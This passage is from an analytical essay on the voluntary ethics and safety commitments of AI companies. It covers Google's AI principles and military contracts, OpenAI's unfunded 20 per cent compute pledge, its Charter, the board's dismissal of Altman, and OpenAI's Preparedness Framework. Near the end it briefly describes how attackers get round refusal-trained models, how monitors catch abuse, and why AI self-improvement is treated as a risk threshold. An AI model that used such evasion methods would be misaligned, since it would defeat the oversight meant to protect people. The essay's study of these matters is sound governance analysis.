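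Ochigame argues more broadly that the technology industry promoted "ethical AI" as part of a strategy to avoid legal restrictions. The many university grants the article lists and the internal emails it quotes are good evidence that the industry paid for much of the field and that the researchers' objections had little effect, but weaker evidence of a common strategy. Companies may fund research that suits them without planning its conclusions together, and Ochigame concedes that some of the work is "useful and nuanced".

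Ochigame says that Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership, discussed at a meeting in January 2019 how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". If this is accurate, Suleyman had lost confidence in what he had helped set up. But he never said so publicly, and neither he nor Ito responded to The Intercept, so it does not count as a repudiation. Ochigame's own departure came in August 2019, immediately after Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, so it was not quite a protest against ethics washing either. Ochigame had contributed research and criticism to the Partnership's statement but had not drafted it.

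### Google's external council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council collapsed before it could give any advice. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) asked it to consider hard questions under Google's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The eight members included Luciano Floridi, the philosopher from the EU expert group, and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Google planned to hold the first meeting in April 2019 and to publish a summary of the discussions.

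Google employees published an open letter on 1 April demanding James's removal (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*). Thousands of employees eventually supported it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, had meanwhile withdrawn, writing on Twitter that the council was not the right forum for him. Accounts differ on whether he resigned or, as Time reported, declined the invitation.

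The pressure led Google to end the council on 4 April. Google said that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment, and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The council had made no recommendations, so neither Acquisti nor the employees were protesting that Google had ignored its advice.

### Advice without a veto

Advisers without a veto can argue, publish and, in the end, resign. Resigning is their strongest sanction because the company loses the names that made its promise credible. But they can do it only once, whereas a board with a veto can block one product and stay to judge the next. After resigning, advisers no longer see unpublished plans, and the company chooses their successors, as Axon did.

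Advisers have good reason to put up with defeats if they expect to do more good by staying, which is presumably why Axon's board had accepted several before June 2022. A company can therefore overrule its advisers repeatedly with few consequences, provided it never angers most of them at the same time. Smith angered most of Axon's board at once by surprising all its members with a plan that touched on several of their old objections.

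A threat to resign can be more effective than a resignation if the company believes it and the decision is still open. Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, used similar reasoning when he told The Intercept (2018) that he would have no chance of changing the decision if he waited until Google had acted, "whereas if I resign beforehand, then there's some chance of impact".

### Poulson and the 2018 principles

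Poulson's resignation was an early test of Google's AI Principles. Google did not say who wrote the principles when it published them in June 2018. In a post to its cloud customers the same day, it credited only its "leading AI researchers" with guiding the text, so it is unclear who decided which applications the company would not pursue.

Less than three months later, Poulson left over Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, his letter cited Google's promises not to build technologies for surveillance that violates international norms or technologies that contravene human rights. He cited the human rights promise again in an article for The Intercept (2018) that December, and complained that Google's leaders had avoided explaining what surveillance they had conceded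 to China. Google replied that it does not comment on individual employees.

Poulson neither drafted nor applied the principles, but he cited them and objected to how Google followed them. Whether Dragonfly violated them is less clear than his letter suggests. The principles covered the design and use of AI, so Google could have argued that a search engine with blocked results fell outside them, and no outside body could have settled the question.

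In July 2019 a Google executive told a US Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly. Poulson, other employees who protested, 14 human rights organisations that wrote to Google, and members of Congress may all have contributed to that decision. Poulson was struck by "how little solidarity" his colleagues had shown when it came to resigning.

### Gebru and Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which researched the harms of AI and tried to get the company to adopt ethical practices. Their work was closer to applying Google's principles than Poulson's was, though there is no good evidence that either of them drafted the principles.

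In late 2020 Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper she had written with Mitchell and others on the risks of large language models, or to remove the names of Google's employees from it. Gebru set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately, in early December. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the company had accepted her resignation and that the paper had ignored relevant research. Gebru said that Google had fired her.

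Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

Both sides could have appealed to the commitment in Google's 2018 principles to "open inquiry, intellectual rigor, integrity, and collaboration". Gebru's supporters saw an attack on open inquiry, while Dean's explanation was about rigour. Google was both a party to the dispute and the judge of what its principles required, so the principles did little to protect the researchers. Gebru's case also shows a weakness in threatening to resign. On Google's account, she set conditions for staying and the company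 declined them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologised for how her departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company, but she did not return.

### The February 2025 revision

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative progress. It dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the change in Google's *Responsible AI*.

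| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause harm | Google goes ahead only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Google weighs benefits against risks in the same way for all its work |
| Weapons | None whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people | No mention of weapons; AI should support national security |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No separate rule |
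| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google's work will "stay consistent with" those principles |

In 2025 Google extended its old balancing test for general harm to everything, including weapons and surveillance. It kept international law and human rights as a standard, which preserved part of the fourth prohibition, but it no longer names a class of products that it will refuse to build on those grounds.

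The old list was narrower than many people remember. Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. While the list was in force, Google also signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the project supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading arms makers. A general-purpose tool does not have injury as its principal purpose, even if a customer uses it in war.

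Google said it revised the principles because AI had grown from a niche research subject into a technology that billions of people use, and because governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which it thought democracies should win. The first two reasons support updating a document from 2018, but only the third explains why a company should stop refusing to make weapons. If democratic governments need the best AI for their defence, a refusal by one of its main developers weakens that defence, a harm that Google did not take into account in 2018.

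Tracy Pizzo Frey had spent five years applying the principles at Google Cloud, where she set up reviews of proposed AI uses. VentureBeat's *Google drops AI weapons ban* (2025) quotes a post in which she wrote, "The last bastion is gone," and said that Google had stood alone in the clarity of its commitments. She is the clearest insider in the case, and she was defending the original text after Google had abandoned it. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), Mitchell said that the removal was "erasing the work" of many people at Google and that the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people directly. Both women had already left Google, so neither was advising the company or had a position there to resign from.

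On 19 February the Office of Senator Markey (2025) asked Pichai why Google had changed its principles and whether it was developing anything that could be considered a weapon. In its report on responsible AI, Google (2026) still presents the revised principles as the guide to its work.

### The 2026 Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the parties state the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told her that this wording does not bind the Pentagon, and that Google must remove technical safeguards if they prevent a lawful use the government wants. Google thus accepted a position much like that of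 Axon's board. It can express a view on how the Pentagon uses its models but cannot veto any use.

Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal before Google concluded it, and the number later reached about a thousand. Larger protests in 2018 had led Google not to renew Project Maven, but this time the company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and the closure of internal mailing lists for the staff's loss of influence. Google also had less reason to fear being the only company to accept such a deal, since OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

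Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to use the threat of resignation to stop Google's Pentagon deal before it was signed. He had not drafted the principles, but he invoked them, along with a 2018 pledge, signed by Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind, not to support lethal autonomous weapons. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) recounts hoping that Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, would threaten to leave, because he thought losing Dean would hurt Google enough to change its mind. Dean publicly opposed AI for autonomous weapons and signed a court brief in support of Anthropic, but Google signed the deal anyway.

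Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat, because the contract contains no binding limits, but Dean may have made it and failed. The agreement may break the weapons pledge, depending on whether supplying a general-purpose model without enforceable limits counts as supporting such weapons. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current language models are too slow and large to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later systems. Hassabis said after the 2025 revision that "nothing's changed about our principles", which Turner considers irreconcilable with the deleted prohibitions. The wording had changed, though Hassabis could have meant the company's underlying values.

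Turner's resignation on 9 June came after the contract was signed and did not undo it. Dean announced his own exit in August, according to Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), too late to serve as a threat against the April deal. Others left that year to protest military work itself, including Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, and René Mayrhofer, an Android security engineer. TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* reported Mayrhofer's resignation.

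Staff opposition had some effect on the Pentagon. In his longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner quotes a *New York Times* report that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had given up Maven and might back out again. Google also withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for autonomous drone swarms after its entry had advanced, though it is unclear whether employee opposition was the reason.

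Before the deal, Turner had written a 25-page proposal to make advice harder to ignore without giving the advisers a veto. Seven senior employees would review military contracts and report to the chief scientist. Google's leaders could overrule them, but each instance would appear in a yearly report to all AI staff. To dissolve the group, the company would have to give notice and disclose every unfixed breach the reviewers had found. Axon's board had no such protection when the company replaced it. Hassabis sent Turner to two senior policy staff for an evaluation, but Turner never received one.

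## OpenAI's Charter and its 20 per cent compute pledge

OpenAI's pledge of July 2023 included a specific figure, 20 per cent of compute, whereas Google's principles contained no numbers, so Google and its critics could argue indefinitely about whether it was following them. Less than a year later, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the pledge, had left OpenAI, and the team they had led no longer existed.

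### The wording of the pledge

OpenAI stated the pledge twice on the same page. At the top, it announced a new team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it repeated the figure, added the words "over the next four years" and assigned the compute to aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. Compute is processing power, mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

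The two sentences differ on who would get the compute. The first suggests that the new team, called Superalignment, would receive all of it. In the second, OpenAI commits the compute to the problem rather than to a team, and it added that it expected "many teams to contribute". OpenAI described its safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as separate, but did not specify which other teams' work would count towards the 20 per cent.

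It is also unclear what total the percentage applied to. The South China Morning Post reported it as a fifth of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips the company had yet to buy. The words "to date" suggest a smaller promise, a fifth of what OpenAI already had in July 2023. That amount would be fixed, so its share of OpenAI's compute would shrink as the company grew. Leike still considered the pledge generous, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

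Even a pledge of a fixed amount of compute doesn't settle when OpenAI must provide it. The table illustrates this with invented figures. OpenAI has 100 units of capacity in the first year, and its capacity triples every year after that. A unit of compute is one unit of capacity running for a year. In the third column, OpenAI spreads a total of 20 units of compute over the four years. In the fourth, it keeps 20 units of capacity running for the team throughout.

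| Year after the pledge | Total capacity | 20 units spread over four years | 20 units running throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| Second | 300 | 5 (1.7%) | 20 (6.7%) |
| Third | 900 | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (2.2%) |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.7%) |
| All four years | 4,000 | 20 (0.5%) | 80 (2%) |

The second reading gives the team four times as much compute as the first, but still takes less than 1 per cent of capacity in the last year. Waiting would also let the company keep its promise with a smaller share of its capacity. If OpenAI provided one unit in each of the first three years and the remaining 17 in the fourth, the last instalment would take only 0.6 per cent of that year's capacity. The researchers would have had good reason to object to such a schedule, because OpenAI had set them the goal of solving the problem within the same four years.

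### What the team received

The team did not know which schedule applied to the 20 per cent pledge. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation based on accounts from half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, cites one source who said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent. According to this source, it could have meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

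In practice, the Superalignment team got its compute the way OpenAI's other researchers did. OpenAI set budgets every quarter, and between budget meetings researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said that managers routinely refused the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

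All the sources agreed that the team never had close to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI meant the team would have that 20 per cent throughout the four years, it broke the pledge. If it meant 5 per cent a year, the evidence is less conclusive, because Kahn doesn't report how much the team received. The four years also run until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that other teams' work on the problem counts. A company would make these arguments to get out of its pledge, but the wording permits them. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing the team's budget.

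On 17 May 2024, shortly after resigning, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". The posts that Kahn quotes don't mention the 20 per cent. Leike's statement still counts as a rejection of how OpenAI kept the pledge, because he had co-written a promise of compute and was now saying publicly that his team lacked it. He did not criticise the pledge's wording or call for a law. Later that month he joined Anthropic to work on alignment again.

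Sutskever, the other author, made no such complaint. When he announced his departure that week, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial" under its current leaders. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They wanted to focus more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones, as OpenAI had begun to set out in its Preparedness Framework. They did not say whether the team had received its compute.

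### Why the promise went unfunded

The pledge was an unfunded promise, because OpenAI announced the compute but left its managers free to spend it on something else. The company reserved no fixed block of chips for the team and published no accounts. Every quarter the researchers had to compete for compute with colleagues whose models would earn money within months, while their own work concerned systems that did not yet exist.

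Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a member of the board, voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and these sources said the team had lost the only person with enough influence to win its budget disputes. Another source disagreed and said the shortages dated from the team's creation. If that source is right, Sutskever's loss of influence made an existing problem worse, and even a co-founder could not get the promise funded while he was in favour.

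The pledge's demand on OpenAI's compute doesn't fully explain the failure either. In the illustrative example, a reservation of 20 units takes a fifth of capacity in the first year and under 1 per cent in the fourth. OpenAI closed the team in its first year, when keeping the pledge on the more generous reading would have hurt its other projects most. A company that meant to phase the compute in could have published a schedule at the start, so that the researchers could plan and outsiders could check whether it was keeping the pledge.

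### The Charter and its authors

OpenAI's Charter dates from April 2018, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit research laboratory. It is an older and broader commitment than the compute pledge, which concerned one team. In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and says its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, as a trustee does for a beneficiary.

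In the Charter's most unusual commitment, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The Charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements.

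This commitment, often called stop-and-assist, requires OpenAI to stop competing with a rival that is about to build AGI first, and to help it instead. But under the Charter, OpenAI itself decides, with no outside judge, whether a rival is close enough to AGI and safe enough to deserve help. It can always conclude that the rival does not share its values.

OpenAI did not name the Charter's authors. It wrote that the document reflected two years of work on its strategy and feedback from "many people internal and external". We therefore can't tell from the document whether any drafter later turned against it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, told Congress the same month that the Charter governed OpenAI's approach to its mission, in the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018). He later co-founded Anthropic. His testimony is good evidence that he was an insider,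 but weaker evidence that he wrote the Charter.

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was a senior researcher at OpenAI when it published the Charter. In an interview summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer*, he says he left because he no longer believed OpenAI's leaders were sincere. He does not cite a clause of the Charter, and he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. Fortune (2025) collected harsher remarks about Altman by Amodei and others, many from books and articles by the journalist Karen Hao. Most are about Altman's character rather than a specific commitment he broke.

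The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) recounts that Hao visited OpenAI for three days and described a "misalignment" between its public claims and its conduct. The most direct attack on the Charter by a former employee came in April 2025, when Todor Markov, a researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called it a "smokescreen" in a declaration filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He thought it had served to attract idealistic staff without restraining the company. Markov was not a documented drafter of the Charter either.

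### The board's dismissal of Altman

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and kept the nonprofit in control of it. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* quotes, put the duty to the mission and to the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit's board could also dismiss the chief executive. On paper, the board had much more power than Axon's ethics board or Google's external council.

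OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had hindered it in carrying out its responsibilities, but it gave no examples. The board's members were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner was an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

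Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal had put the sale in doubt. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

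Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI that week, said the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" (Fortune, 2023), which suggests that the removal was not simply an attempt to enforce the Charter. He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models. Shear was new to the company and trying to calm its staff, but later evidence largely supports his account.

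### Toner and McCauley against their successors

Toner and McCauley published *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* in The Economist on 26 May 2024. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI could be a model of responsible self-governance. They now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they asked governments to regulate. They also warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect large ones.

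Toner and McCauley's argument is about information as well as money. Part-time directors rely on executives to tell them what the company is doing. Toner and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had privately brought them grave concerns about Altman, including allegations of lying. Two days later, Toner said on the podcast The TED AI Show that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. A board that is misinformed in this way cannot tell whether the company is keeping its promises. If it then dismisses the chief executive, the investors and employees who stand to lose money have a strong incentive to reverse the decision.

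Two of their successors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine on 30 May. They rejected the account, citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown of trust between it and Altman, not out of concern over product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

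The review is evidence against the popular story that the board had discovered a dangerous technology. It weakens Toner and McCauley's argument less, because a board that cannot trust the chief executive cannot oversee safety, whatever first caused the distrust. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, so outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale weighed the allegations. Taylor and Summers also had a stake in the outcome, because they were responsible for the company that Toner and McCauley said could not govern itself.

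Their two critics, Toner and McCauley, also had a stake, having lost a very public fight. But they did not need the article to defend the dismissal, and they went beyond blaming Altman to reject voluntary promises in general, at least when the promises depend on a company's own board. One board's defeat cannot prove that general claim, but it does show that directors with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last.

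### Sutskever's deposition

Musk's 2024 lawsuit led to testimony on some of these events. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. On 1 October 2025 his lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition.

Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the independent directors' request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. His testimony supports Toner and McCauley's statement that senior leaders had raised serious concerns with them, and makes it unlikely that the two invented the problem after they lost their seats.

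The deposition also weakened the case for how the board acted. Much of the memo rested on screenshots and reports from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He thought the board had rushed the process because its members lacked experience. So the directors may have been right to distrust Altman and still have prepared badly to confront a company whose staff and investors supported him.

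Sutskever recalled that executives had warned the board that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, and that Toner had replied, in effect, that this would be consistent with the mission. The idea shocked many people at the company, but the Charter said OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build beneficial AGI, so the company's survival was never the mission. Sutskever also testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend. He opposed the merger, and it did not happen.

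His testimony contrasts sharply with his farewell message of May 2024, in which he declared his confidence in Altman's leadership about half a year after writing the memo. He may have changed his mind, or he may have wanted to leave without a quarrel. He testified that he left because he had a new vision that better suited a new company. Whatever his reasons, a departing employee's public praise is poor evidence that the employee had no complaints.

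### The trial of 2026

The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. Musk sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. Neither claim depended on the compute pledge, so the court did not have to decide how many GPUs the Superalignment team had received.

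Much of the dispute concerned events before the Charter. Musk's lawyers used a November 2017 entry in Brockman's private diary to argue that the other founders had secretly planned to make money. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* accused Musk of quoting the diary selectively. OpenAI (2024) had already published a timeline in which Musk agreed in summer 2017 that a for-profit company was the next step, then demanded majority ownership and absolute control. If that is accurate, Musk was poorly placed to object to profit as such. The public could still have been wronged, because a donor's consent does not release a charity from its duty to the people it serves.

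The trial also produced evidence in OpenAI's favour on safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's conversion to a more conventional company, quotes testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. His testimony is evidence that OpenAI's directors can slow a product down. However, he was describing his own committee's work, and he gave too little detail for an outsider to judge how long or costly the delays were.

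On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours and answered only the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing. The limit was three years (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the case. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to DW. Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

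The verdict therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises. It contained no finding either way on whether Altman had honoured the mission, despite the testimony that embarrassed him.

### How the speakers' incentives differ

Musk had a large sum at stake in his lawsuit against OpenAI and owned a competing AI company. Neither side's lawyers had any reason to present documents that helped the other. The documents each side produced are therefore better evidence than its account of them, provided the opponent had a chance to supply any missing pages. Musk had also left OpenAI's board in February 2018, two months before it published the Charter. He could testify about the promises made to him as a founder and donor, but he was not an insider to the Charter in the way Toner and McCauley were.

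A witness risks prosecution for lying under oath and has to answer questions that a press statement can avoid. That is why Sutskever's memo is on the record in his own words. But witnesses answer only what lawyers ask, and the lawyers asked about Altman's removal because it served their case. Sutskever could also still misremember events from two years earlier. When he testified, he had a financial interest in OpenAI and was running a rival laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, so he had a stake in the success of both.

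Departing employees choose what to say and when. Leike spoke within days of leaving about a shortage he had dealt with himself, which is an advantage over accounts recalled later in litigation. But nobody cross-examined him, and he had reason to explain why his team had not achieved more. Staff also had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares that OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk.

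These interests matter less than usual for the compute pledge, because people with different positions gave similar accounts. Leike complained under his own name, several anonymous colleagues supported him, and OpenAI did not publish figures to refute them. Accounts of the board crisis agree on less. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and WilmerHale all described a loss of trust in Altman, but they disagreed about how justified it was and whether it had anything to do with safety.

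### The Charter after the restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. One required the new company to adopt the Charter, which OpenAI had written for itself, as the principles for carrying out its mission.

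Campaigners disagree about how firmly this binds OpenAI to stop-and-assist. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode on the restructuring, the presenters say the Charter, which contains that promise, "remains binding". Not For Private Gain is more cautious in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaign welcomed the concession but argued that the promise would be legally binding only if OpenAI wrote it into the company's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI had not done. The more cautious view seems right, because only OpenAI can judge when the promise applies. Officials could ask why the company had ignored the Charter, but they would struggle to prove that a particular rival was close enough to AGI and safe enough to help.

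*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a newer statement from OpenAI, lists five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". But he no longer mentions stepping aside for a rival, as Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he does not explain this omission or say whether the new list replaces the Charter.

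OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, Fortune (2026) reported. The change has attracted more suspicion than it deserves. The new statement, that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", repeats the Charter's definition of the mission, which never included "safely". OpenAI committed itself to safety elsewhere in the Charter, so the filing alone does not show that it abandoned that commitment.

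The nonprofit's ability to enforce any of this is a more serious concern. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, although the agreement required a second by late October. Almost everyone responsible for holding the company to the Charter therefore also helped run the company. The campaign asked OpenAI to state in its first annual report on the mission whether it still stood by stop-and-assist and what it had done to prepare for it.

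## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the resignation of its lead drafter

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, unlike its Charter and its compute pledge, sets out when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI published the framework in December 2023 and issued a new version in April 2025. David Robinson, who says he led the drafting of the current version, resigned in October 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture is broken. Two months before he resigned, OpenAI had paused some of its work on a new model because of a threshold in the framework.

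### How the framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High for models that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that create an unprecedented one.

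In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new agent comparable to the most dangerous known ones, or if it can complete the whole process without human help. In self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would. One sign of Critical is that OpenAI advances its models by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

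Before a release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and can ask for slower studies, for example with outside experts or in a laboratory. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, what would prevent it and how much risk would remain.

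Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, and it promised to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis posted on an online forum, also notes that these safeguards were missing.

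The advisory group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without them. OpenAI states explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board can overrule him, through its Safety and Security Committee. Zico Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial suggests that the committee has used its authority. Like Axon's ethics board, the advisory group has no veto, although its members see test results that outsiders never will.

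### What changed between 2023 and 2025

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
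| Condition for further development | Risk of "high" or below after safeguards | Safeguards during development at Critical; a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors examine the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and it is feasible |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | "Deprioritized" |
| Staff | A Preparedness team that reports monthly | No team named |
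| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on conditions |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as more sharply focused on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements. That is partly right about the condition for release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff ran the same tests on a model with and without its safeguards, and the score with safeguards decided whether the company could release it. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score well on such tests even if a skilled attacker can get round the refusals. In 2025 OpenAI called this method "flawed" and instead began examining each safeguard, for example by measuring how often testers break through it and how quickly monitors catch abuse.

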